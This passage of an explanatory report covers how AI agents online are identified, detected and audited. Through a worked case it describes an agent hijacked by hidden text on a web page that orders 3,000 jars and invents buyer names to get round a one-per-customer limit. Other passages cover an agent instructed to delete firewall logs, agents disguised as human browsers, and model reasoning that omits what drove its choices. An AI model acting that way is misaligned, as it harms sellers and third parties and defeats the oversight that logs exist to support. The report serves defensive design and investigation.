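In a replay attack, a dishonest employee of a company that relays the web shop's traffic might copy one of the purchasing agent's signed requests and reuse its signature. If the signature covers only the shop's domain, he can attach it to any other request to that shop until it expires, so a request to view the catalogue could become an order. Signing the page and the type of request prevents this. But unless the signature also covers a hash of the order, he could still change a signed order for 200 jars into one for 3,000. The draft makes the hash optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, but a shop that takes orders from agents should require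 it.

An attacker could still send the original order again. The shop can prevent this by recording each nonce and rejecting any order that reuses one. Cloudflare keeps no such record, according to Rijo, and it suggests that signatures expire after about a minute. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. If the shop doesn't check nonces, an attacker who sends one copy per second could get 60 copies accepted before a one-minute signature expires, or 86,400 before a 24-hour signature does.

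**Stolen keys.** A thief who has the private key can sign new requests whenever he likes, so a short expiry on signatures doesn't stop him. Purchaser Ltd can remove the key from its directory, but websites don't fetch the directory for every request. Suppose they may store it for 24 hours, as in the draft's example. If Purchaser Ltd removes the key at 10:00, a shop that last fetched the directory at 9:59 could accept the thief's orders until 9:59 the next morning. Meunier and Major define no method of *revocation*, which means declaring a key void before it would otherwise expire. Providers can only shorten the storage time, which increases traffic to their directories.

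Short-lived keys, such as those that expire after a day, limit the damage from a theft even if nobody notices it. Providers can also keep a key in a secure chip that makes signatures but never releases the key. An intruder can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but one who controls the server may be able to make the chip sign requests until someone cuts off that access. With *hardware attestation*, the chip signs a statement confirming that it holds the key and, in some designs, identifying the software the machine is running. Others can check the statement against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.

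Delegation credentials need protection too. Anyone who copies an ordinary *bearer token* can use it. A token with *proof of possession* is tied to a key, and its holder must produce a new signature with that key each time, so someone who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the key. In joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

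None of these measures helps if an attacker takes control of the genuine agent. Text on a web page might persuade the purchasing agent to order 3,000 jars, and its software would sign the order correctly. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted text borrowing the user's authority. The agencies' guidance gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to a company's contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

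*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, therefore recommends limiting the action as well as checking the sender. Before anything important, a service could apply a spending cap or ask the person to confirm. Afterwards, it should issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the action. These measures work whether the request comes from a hijacked agent, an impostor or a careless customer. But an attacker can still spend up to the cap, and the genuine signature will make the shop owner look responsible.

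### DigiNotar and the public certificate logs

A website that checks an agent's signature also relies on certificate authorities, because the supplier's server uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached Purchaser Ltd's real website. If an attacker had a false certificate for that domain and could redirect the supplier's traffic, he could present his own key directory.

A break-in at a single certificate authority can harm many people. In 2011, an intruder broke into the systems of the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one valid for all of Google's main sites. Somebody used it to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but missed the Google one and did not warn the public. The attack came to light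 in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

Google once had no general way to find out that another company had issued a certificate in its name. Its engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue. The owner of a domain can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates without evidence of logging, so an attacker who wants to fool its users has to leave a public trace.

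In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for Google's own domain without permission. Further investigation turned up many more improper certificates, and browser makers eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. However, the logs reveal a false certificate only after an authority has issued it, and only if someone is monitoring them.

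Agents have only part of this protection. Purchaser Ltd could find a false certificate for its domain in the logs. But an intruder who got into its web server could add a key to the real directory without needing a new certificate, and the Web Bot Auth draft does not provide for a public log of agents' keys. Such a log would be a sensible addition, at least for agents that can spend money.

### Signed telephone calls in the United States

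American telephone companies have more experience with signatures that say little about the caller's intentions. Fraudsters had long made their calls appear to come from a local number or a bank. Since mid-2021, federal rules have required large telephone companies to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where the call starts gives it one of three grades:

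- **A:** the company knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number.
- **B:** it knows the customer but has not established a right to the number.
- **C:** it only passes on a call from elsewhere, such as from abroad.

The receiving company checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious. Some calls lose their signatures when they pass through older equipment.

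Many unwanted calls still arrive with valid signatures. A company that makes millions of nuisance calls can rent real numbers and correctly receive an A, the top grade. TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls, has repeatedly found signed robocalls in its monthly statistics, including some with an A. A signature helps people decide whether to answer only if it is rarer among unwanted calls than among others. If 40% of all calls and 40% of unwanted calls carry an A, the grade doesn't help people tell which calls are wanted.

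Telephone companies can also award the wrong grade. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a local Democratic politician who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, had given them an A. It later paid $1 million to settle the case with the Federal Communications Commission and agreed to check more carefully.

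The signature did not protect the voters, but it tied the calls to a company that had vouched for them and that a regulator could penalise. Web Bot Auth could do the same for agents if providers were held responsible for the customers whose requests they sign. A grade like those for telephone calls might also help. The glass supplier could then treat an agent differently depending on whether Purchaser Ltd had checked its customer's identity or knew only an email address. But the supplier would need some way to penalise a provider that gave every customer the top grade.

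### Who signs and who checks

The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues found only one agent that signed its requests, ChatGPT Agent. Other large companies have since started signing theirs, but mostly for only part of their traffic.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the newer cloud browser in ChatGPT Work also signs its requests. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host many websites, verify these signatures automatically. At launch, the cloud browser could not log in to websites or complete payments, so the signatures did not yet cover the actions that matter most to trace.

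Google added instructions for checking its agents' signatures to its documentation on May 4, 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026). Only some of Google's agents use the Web Bot Auth protocol, and even those don't sign every request. Google advises websites to keep checking addresses and names as well (*Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*). Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12 without announcing it, according to DataDome findings reported by Rijo (2026) in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Few of Muse's requests carry a signature so far.

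Visa and Mastercard were early adopters. In October 2025, they worked with Cloudflare to build their systems for agent purchases on the same technology. They have an interest in it because someone has to bear the loss when an impostor pays with another person's card.

For now, a website can't treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud, because people's browsers and most honest agents don't sign their requests. The supplier could accept a signature where there is one, fall back on the published addresses where there isn't, and require stronger proof for large orders. It should also finish the check before it accepts an order. Google suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer first and verify the signature afterwards, penalising the sender's later requests if the check fails. That is reasonable for a page of text, but the supplier might already be packing the order when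 the check fails.

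## Agents that show no identity, or one that leads nowhere

Most legitimate agents still send unsigned requests, so a dishonest operator can leave his agent's requests unsigned without standing out. If a shop requires an identity, he can present one that leads to somebody else. The table sorts the main cases by where an investigation gets stuck.

| Case | What the glass supplier sees | Where the trail ends | What still helps |
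|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passes as a human visitor | An ordinary browser | At a network address | Detection by behaviour, and rules that apply to every customer |
| The identity belongs to a front person or rests on stolen documents | A valid credential | At someone who never ran the agent | Stricter checks and fast revocation |
| A thief has taken over a customer's account | A customer with a good record | At the customer | Confirming unusual orders with the customer by another route |
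| The model runs on the operator's own hardware | Any of the above | Before any vendor's log | Records held by shops, banks and network companies |
| The agent provider is in a country that does not cooperate | A valid signature from a foreign company | At a company that does not answer | Limits on that provider's agents |

In the four-link calculation, a disguise makes it harder to tie an act to an account, while a front person makes it harder to trace the account to the operator. An operator can combine these methods, some of which leave more evidence than others. Investigators can question a front person, who may know who paid him, whereas the owner of a stolen passport probably knows nothing. A hijacked account is likely to be useful only briefly, because its owner may notice strange orders and complain.

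### Making identity worth having

The main answer to evasion is to treat agents better if they identify themselves. Relying parties can refuse unidentified agents, charge them or limit what they can do. The glass supplier could give identified customers 30 days' credit and require everyone else to pay before it packs their orders. That would have prevented the loss from the 3,000 orders even if the supplier had never noticed that an agent was placing them.

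Many of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested refused software only when it declared itself an AI agent, so operators currently often have an incentive not to identify their agents.

Refusing unidentified agents also barely hinders fraudsters until nearly every shop does it. Suppose 1,000 shops sell glassware online and a fraudster's agent can cheat 50 of them a week. If 600 shops refuse unidentified agents, he still has 400 to choose from, and he has to cut back only when more than 950 refuse. An honest operator looking for the best price is affected much sooner, because her unidentified agent misses a fifth of the offers when 200 shops refuse. When a minority of shops refuse, they therefore mainly persuade honest operators to identify their agents. They also protect themselves, partly by sending the fraudster to their competitors.

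A shop acting alone may even earn more by letting unidentified agents in. Suppose it earns $5 on each honest order from such agents, and one order in 200 is a fraud that costs it $400. The frauds cost $2 per order on average, so the shop still makes about $3 per order. It could add a $2 surcharge, but then honest customers would pay for other people's frauds. A $20 deposit, returned once the customer has paid, is fairer. An honest buyer loses almost nothing, while somebody placing 3,000 false orders has to put down $60,000.

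Websites that mainly offer text can instead charge bots for access, for example through Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" service. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that a site still has to detect a bot before it can charge for the bot's access.

These restrictions also burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A deposit usually requires a payment method that reveals a name, and a limit of ten pages an hour could make an agent useless to a journalist who wants it to read a company's published accounts. Sites can reduce the harm by letting anonymous agents read freely and applying the stricter rules only to orders and messages.

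Refusing to deal with such an agent does not directly protect victims who never deal with it. Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer whom an agent attacked in an article, could not turn it away. Only the services where the agent had accounts could have done that, and they lost little or nothing from the article. Card fraud is different, because a shop that accepts a stolen card often has to refund the payment and so has a reason to check its customers. Those checks also protect cardholders who never deal with the agent. Third parties can expect such protection only where the business dealing with the agent bears some of the loss.

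### Recognising agents by their behaviour

A rule for unidentified agents works only if a website can tell them from people. Detection systems check a visitor's browser setup and how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

Wang and colleagues built a test website on which seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and wrote in a forum. Each agent completed 1,000 sessions, and the students completed 546 between them. The researchers trained software on 80% of the sessions to tell the agents from the students and from one another, then tested it on the rest. They scored it with the F1 measure, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 if there are none. The software scored 0.82 using browser characteristics alone and 0.9994 using behaviour alone, and it made no errors using both. Cloudflare's bot detection recognised only one of the seven agents.

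These error rates are very low, but the test contained only about 109 human sessions. Even with no mistakes in 109 sessions, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be 2.5%. At that rate, a shop with 98,000 human visitors and 2,000 agents a day would wrongly flag 2,450 people a day, more than the number of agents. The students also came from a single university, and people who use assistive technology may type and scroll differently. A shop would do better to have such a detector trigger an extra step, such as confirming a large order, than to have it block visitors.

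*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested two older detectors that could only choose between "human" and "bot". They classified 39.1% and 34.5% of AI agents as human. Adding a third category for agents removed this error on the same benchmark. However, the detectors relied on traces of the software that controls the browser, not on how an agent reasons, so a new version of that software could make them less accurate. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026) reported that deliberately disguised agents could pass as human when tested against Wang and colleagues' detector.

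*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on each of nine websites set up with commonly used defences. Neither a file with instructions for bots to stay away nor a filter on declared names stopped any of the agents. Two agents got through every defence, including puzzles meant to keep software out, although one did so with only one of the two models tested. Combining several defences stopped most of the other agents, but the researchers warn that a series of puzzles may also put off honest visitors.

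Fayolle and colleagues could still distinguish all six agents from people by combining network and browser data. Agents running in a "stealth" mode were often easier to recognise, because the disguise introduced inconsistencies. A disguise that defeats one check can make an agent easier to detect with another. This gives websites some reason to combine different kinds of background checks, which require no effort from honest visitors, before adding more puzzles.

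### Perplexity's unlabelled agents

Some agents go unlabelled because their providers think they are entitled to. Perplexity, an AI search company, has had two disputes about this.

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising some of its web traffic. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all bots, and found that Perplexity could still answer detailed questions about them. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from addresses that Perplexity did not list, labelled as an ordinary Chrome browser. It estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that an assistant that opens a page to answer a user's question is not a crawler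 and should have the same access as the user.

The two companies disagreed about whose requests these were. Signatures could have identified the requests that Perplexity acknowledged, but the lack of a signature would not have shown where a request came from.

Perplexity's dispute with Amazon is about purchases by the assistant in its browser, Comet, which can shop in a user's own Amazon account. Amazon alleges in its complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that it told Perplexity that agents had to act transparently in its store. Amazon then introduced a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and says an updated version of Comet got past it within 24 hours. Search Engine Journal reports that Amazon demanded in October that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome. Perplexity answered that Comet acts for users who have given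 it access to their accounts and inherits their permissions. Amazon sued in November.

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to send a name that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. Amazon had already said that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store, so Perplexity had nothing to gain by labeling the assistant.

In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon's store, holding that it needed Amazon's permission as well as its users'. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization. The assistant takes screenshots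 on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, the court concluded that the user was the one accessing the store. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) adds that the judges worried Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

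The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary ban, not the final outcome, and an agent that contacts a shop directly from its provider's servers might be treated differently. The court also left contract claims open and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its user terms. Amazon asked for a rehearing and, according to MLex (2026), argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10.

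Amazon then turned to contract law. Its amended complaint, filed on September 21, also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent Muse, which Amazon says does not identify itself while browsing. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. About three weeks later, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests.

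For now, a provider whose agent works through the user's own computer has a good defence against US anti-hacking claims, even if the agent is unlabelled. The user may still be breaking the shop's terms. In a comment published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if more websites set such terms, people could get into legal trouble just for not checking each site's rules. But he also asks why the law should not back a shop that has clearly said it does not want agents.

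A label would tell Amazon less about responsibility than the dispute might suggest, because the assistant shops in a logged-in account and Amazon already knows which customer to hold to an order. Without a label, though, it cannot see whether the customer or the agent chose the goods, which matters if the customer disputes the order or if a fault in one agent product causes thousands of bad purchases. These are good reasons to require labels on agents that buy things. But providers will resist as long as shops can use the label to block a competitor's agent. A labelling rule would be more likely to succeed if it also restricted such blocking, as the proposed US AI AGENT Act does.

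### The price of a false identity

A fraudster who cannot avoid showing an identity may buy a false one. If it costs *c*, each abuse earns *g*, and someone revokes the identity after *n* abuses, evasion pays when

n × g > c.

The cheapest identities cost almost nothing. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the price of phone verification for fake online accounts over the year to July 2025 and found averages of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. The table uses the American price for the phone check. Its other figures are invented, including the $60 for an identity that passes a document and selfie check.

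| Check and revocation | Cost of the identity | Gain per abuse | Abuses before revocation | Profit per identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number, slow | $0.26 | $2 | 50 | $99.74 |
| Phone number, fast | $0.26 | $2 | 5 | $9.74 |
| Document and selfie, slow | $60 | $2 | 50 | $40 |
| Document and selfie, fast | $60 | $2 | 5 | −$50 |

Faster revocation alone cuts the profit by 90%, but the fraudster can make up for that by opening ten times as many accounts. The stricter document check alone also leaves him with a profit. Together they make him lose $50 on every identity. With the document check in place, someone has to revoke the identity before the thirtieth abuse for him to lose money.

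Revoking identities cannot solve the problem if a single abuse earns more than an identity costs, because the fraudster can always commit at least one before losing the identity. Against a $10,000 fraud, a shop needs a safeguard that works before the loss, such as holding the goods until the payment is final.

The number of abuses also depends on how fast the agent works. If revocation takes an hour, limiting new identities to ten orders an hour keeps the number at about ten. Sharing information matters just as much. If 100 shops each block an identity only after it has abused them five times, the fraudster can abuse it 500 times. If the first shop's complaint leads a registrar or agent provider to suspend the identity everywhere, the total is not much more than five.

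Researchers have long studied limits on newcomers in work on online reputation. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when people can easily replace a name, communities have to distrust newcomers to some extent. Honest newcomers then suffer for the behaviour of people who keep coming back under new names. A shop could let a new customer's agent spend $50 in its first month and raise the limit as the customer pays her bills. A fraudster would then have to spend time building up each identity, which raises *c*. Tang and Saadé recommend something similar for agents in general. They want it to be possible to withdraw authorization at any time, depending on how an agent behaves and on other signs of risk.

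However, if stricter sign-up checks make false identities expensive, accounts that have already passed become more attractive to steal, since the checks don't raise the cost of stealing them. Revoking a stolen account also hurts its real owner, who needs a quick way to get it back. A shop that tightens its sign-up check should therefore protect existing accounts better at the same time.

### Checks by model vendors and compute providers

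An agent may never show itself to its victim, but if it uses a hosted model, it still has to go through the model's vendor. The vendor can therefore check its customers on behalf of people who will never deal with those customers' agents.

OpenAI introduced such a check in April 2025 for organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models in their own software. Somebody from the organisation had to submit a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. A front person could verify about four organisations a year, which makes it harder to replace banned accounts. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from China and other places where it does not offer its services. An identity check alone might miss these companies, since a subsidiary's staff may have valid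 identity documents.

These checks cover only the vendor's direct customer. Purchaser Ltd could pass them easily and then sell its agent to anyone with an email address. A vendor that wants to know who is using its models would have to require agent providers to check their own customers, at least those whose agents can spend money or contact strangers.

A fraudster can also look for the vendor that checks its customers least. If nine vendors ask for an identity document and a tenth asks for nothing, he can use the tenth and lose only whatever its model does worse. When that vendor or an agent provider is in a country that does not cooperate with investigators, relying parties can treat its agents as unidentified even if their signatures are valid. That gives the company a reason to check its customers, but until it does, the agents of all its honest customers are treated as unidentified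 too.

Companies that rent out computing power could also check their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Egan and Heim had suggested a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), covering only customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Running a finished model takes far less, so a check that applies only to large training runs would miss a fraudster who rents a few chips for his agent. Checking every rental would cover him, but it would also burden small customers, such as students who rent a chip for an afternoon.

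### Models on the operator's own hardware

None of these companies sees an agent whose model runs on the operator's own computers. Operators can do this with *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. Chocron and colleagues point out that many people instead use these models through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which link each call to an account just as OpenAI does. But when operators run the model themselves, no vendor has a log to search or an account to close.

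The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind, and in late 2026 they are still only some months behind. Abusers therefore need a vendor's model, and appear in its records, only for tasks that require the newest models. If a hosted model becomes good enough for a certain fraud in January, an open-weight model may be good enough by the summer, and a fraudster can then use it to avoid the vendor's logs. For simple abuses such as writing spam, open-weight models have been good enough for years.

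Many operators still use hosted models because running their own is expensive and takes effort. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes of memory, which requires nine 80-gigabyte chips. Most people who want to run a model of that size would have to rent the chips from a company, which would also have customer records. Smaller models run on a good laptop but are less capable.

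Chocron and colleagues argue that malicious operators, like everyone else, choose hosted models because these are easy to use and the most capable. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code supports this. However, the incidents vendors report all involve hosted models, so they can't show how much misuse happens elsewhere. Better tracing by vendors may also push more misuse onto private hardware. When an agent on private hardware places false orders, investigators have to start with records from the shop, the bank and the network company.

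## Recording what an agent did

Shops, banks and model vendors can help an investigator only if their records contain the right details. The most useful record of an agent's activity is an *action log*, which lists in time order what the agent did, with the inputs, results and approvals involved. An ordinary web server log lists requests and their times, but an agent's log must also include whom the agent acted for and what it had read beforehand. An investigator may need both to tell fraud from a malfunction or an attack on the agent.

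### A log of the jar orders

Suppose one log recorded the actions of both the shop owner's purchasing agent and the second agent, which placed the 3,000 orders. In the invented entries below, the shop owner is customer 207, her purchasing agent is instance 8841 and the second agent is instance 5120.

| Time | Instance | Operator | Delegated by | Tool | Arguments | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
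| Mon 16:02:10 | 8841 | 207 | Operator | Check stock | Preserving jars | 40 left | Not needed |
| Mon 16:03:25 | 8841 | 207 | Operator | Send task | To 5120: buy 200 jars, at most $2,000 | Accepted | Operator, 16:03:02 |
| Tue 01:58:40 | 5120 | 207 | 8841 | Open web page | Price comparison site | Page saved as file 77 | Not needed |
| Tue 01:59:30 | 5120 | 207 | 8841 | Place order | 3,000 jars at $8 | Refused: one jar per customer | None |
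| Tue 02:00:05 | 5120 | 207 | 8841 | Place order | 1 jar at $8, buyer "A. Miller" | Order 60001 accepted | None |
| *2,998 similar entries* | | | | | | | |
| Tue 06:10:00 | 5120 | 207 | 8841 | Place order | 1 jar at $8, buyer "T. Berg" | Order 63000 accepted | None |

The shop owner approved 200 jars for at most $2,000, and her agent passed this on correctly. The quantity changed only after the second agent opened a price comparison site, so an investigator should search the saved copy of that page for hidden instructions. The log also explains the invented names, since the agent started using them half a minute after the supplier refused a single large order. The log does not prove that the page caused the change, but without it the investigator would not know that the agent had read the page.

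In reality, Purchaser Ltd would hold the first two entries and the second agent's provider would hold the rest. That provider could fill in the operator column only if the purchasing agent passed on the customer reference with the task.

In their 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies abroad recommend a unified log of everything that agents send one another. They also want organisations to keep human-readable records of which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved and any change to its identity or permissions. A company can do this fairly easily for its own agents, but two companies would first have to agree on which fields to record.

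### Five conditions for a defensible audit

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a system's records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on what an agent did.

*Action recoverability* means that the log contains the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them. Nian and colleagues measure this with two numbers, action coverage (the share of relevant actions logged) and record fidelity (the share of necessary details recorded for those actions), because a log can list every action but omit necessary details. Suppose an auditor needs four facts to reconstruct an order: its time, the tool, the arguments and the result. If a log lists all 3,000 orders but keeps only the time and the tool, its action coverage is 100% and its record fidelity is 50%. The auditor could tell that the agent placed 3,000 orders, but not what it ordered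 or from whom.

*Lifecycle coverage* means the log covers the whole run, including failed attempts, retries and approvals. If the jar log contained only completed orders, the refusal at 01:59 would be missing, and nobody could see that the agent was getting around a limit. Nian and colleagues consider this one of the most neglected conditions in existing tools. Even their own measure cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, so they suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

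*Policy checkability* means that software can tell from the log whether the agent kept to a given rule. *Responsibility attribution* means that an auditor can trace each action back through every tool and agent to the person who started the task, as the "Delegated by" column allows for the jar orders. *Evidence integrity* means that nobody can change the log unnoticed, for example because chained hashes and signatures would reveal the change. An auditor who cannot rule out changes cannot use the log to check any of the other conditions, because whoever benefits from a gap may have created it.

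A log does not have to be perfect to meet these conditions. Nian and colleagues let each organisation set its own minimum values but don't say how high these should be. A sensible minimum depends on which actions the log could be missing. Coverage of 99% would leave out about 30 of the 3,000 orders, which would hardly affect the supplier's case. For an agent that makes a hundred small payments and one large transfer, the same coverage could leave out the transfer.

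### Removing the approval column

Suppose Purchaser Ltd has a rule that an agent may exceed an approved budget only if the operator approves the extra spending. At $8 a jar, the 251st order, placed at 02:20:55, took the total over the $2,000 budget. The approval entry for that order is "None", so the agent broke the rule.

Without the approval column, the log would still show the order, its price and the instance that placed it, but not whether the shop owner had approved a larger budget on her phone at 02:20. If she denied approving it, neither she nor Purchaser Ltd could use these entries to prove whether she had.

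Nian and colleagues proved that a missing field can make a rule uncheckable. Software can reach a verdict on a rule only if the relevant log entries together contain every field needed to check it. Otherwise the outcome is "undecidable", however many events the log contains.

The proof implies that a designer should first write down the rules an auditor will need to check, then list the fields each rule requires, and only then settle the format of the log. The software must write "None" in the approval field when nobody approved the order, because an empty field could also mean that the software failed to record an approval.

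Without the "Delegated by" column, an auditor could not tell which of the shop owner's agents had set the task, or whether she had given it to the second agent herself. The auditor would also need the arguments to see the change from 200 jars to 3,000. Another company's records can sometimes fill such a gap. For instance, if the shop owner approves purchases through her bank's app, the bank may have a record of whether she did so that night.

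Even a complete log does not always show whether an agent broke a rule. A rule such as "do not reveal anything that could identify a customer" calls for judgement, and two auditors with the same log might disagree.

### Who should keep the log

Four parties or systems could record the jar orders, and each has a different weakness as a source of evidence.

| Kept by | Main strength | Main weakness |
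|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Can note the purpose of each step | May leave out, invent or delete entries, especially if somebody has hijacked it |
| The software around the model | Handles every tool call, result and approval | Usually under the control of the provider or operator, who may be at fault |
| The model vendor | Has the exact text that went into and came out of the model, outside the operator's control | Learns what a tool did only from what the software sends back to the model |
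| The service acted upon | Has its own record of what arrived | Has no record of the instructions or approvals behind it |

The software around the model is usually the best place for the main log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this software the *harness*. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, and it may contain the checkpoints where a person approves an action. It can therefore record nearly all the fields in the sample log without relying on the model to report them.

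The harness's log can still miss what happens inside a tool. If the second agent had written a short program to place the orders, the harness might have recorded one action, "run program", instead of 3,000 orders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the part of the system that an organisation monitors. The log should therefore include the text of any program the agent writes and the network requests that program makes.

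The guidance also gives an example of why agents should not be able to change their own logs. A company lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad access to the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, destroying the evidence in the firewall logs. The agencies recommend running agents in separate environments from which they cannot write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log entries before it is carried out.

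These measures do not protect the log from the company that runs the harness. If the second agent's provider had a faulty product, it might prefer a log that showed only 200 of the 3,000 orders. The supplier's records would show the other 2,800, so an investigator should compare logs from at least two parties with different interests. The agencies recommend a similar check inside an organisation, where independent monitoring systems compare agents' reports with the system logs.

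### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

If the second agent's instance has ended, an investigator who wants to know why it placed 3,000 orders can only ask a new copy, which will construct a plausible answer from whatever records it receives. Running the same task again is also unreliable. The agencies point out that agents may act differently even when their instructions look identical, because models choose their output partly at random and the websites they visit change.

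Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is better evidence because it was written at the time of the event. But it may leave out what influenced the model. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

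Those models are old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. The experiment still shows that reasoning can look complete while omitting what decided the outcome. The second agent might have written that it placed the large order because demand for jars was rising, when the real cause was hidden text on the comparison site. An investigator who trusted that explanation would have no reason to open file 77.

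Written reasoning is still worth logging as a source of leads. The agencies recommend recording it and flagging cases in which an agent's stated intentions don't match its behaviour. If an agent writes that it will order 200 jars and then tries to order 3,000, software can stop the order immediately. But in a dispute about what the agent did or who approved it, the log entries from the harness and the supplier should count for more than the agent's written reasoning.

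### How well current systems keep records

In Staufer and colleagues' index, 10 of 30 agent products gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions. This is a fairly direct measure of current practice, but it may understate how much is recorded, since providers can keep records that they don't show to customers.

Nian and colleagues offer less direct evidence from an automated scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings and rated 44% of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that software with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the findings do not measure the quality of the projects' logs.

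The figure of 617 may also overstate the number of real weaknesses. The researchers used their own scanner, and only 134 findings were in its highest confidence group. When they ran a later version of the scanner on another platform, OpenClaw, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those reflected permissions that OpenClaw grants deliberately, so the share of false alarms may be lower for the six projects.

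Good logs do not seem to slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program from the same research group that checks each tool call before it takes effect and records the arguments, the output and the decision. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But its records identified only the calling agent and its session, not the full chain of delegation behind the call. In the jar case, the log might not be enough to trace the second agent to the shop owner.

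### Recovering evidence when the log is missing

Sometimes only an agent's text survives, for example when somebody copies it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to find out which agent wrote which part of a text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from a list of likely candidates. Their method slightly changes each candidate's odds in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key. An auditor who has all the keys can later check which agent's pattern best fits each stretch of text and mark a boundary where the best fit changes.

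The researchers tested the method on conversations among four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. It assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. Earlier methods of marking text, adapted to the task, assigned 74% to 84% correctly. Two language models given only the unmarked text assigned at most 33% correctly.

A harder test used transcripts of failed tasks in which annotators had identified the agent responsible and its decisive mistake. Three search methods found the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases when the transcripts included the agents' names, but in at most 4% when the names were removed. Adding the hidden patterns raised this to between 22% and 24%. Without names, the methods found the decisive mistake in 3% to 10% of cases, and the patterns raised this only to between 4% and 15%.

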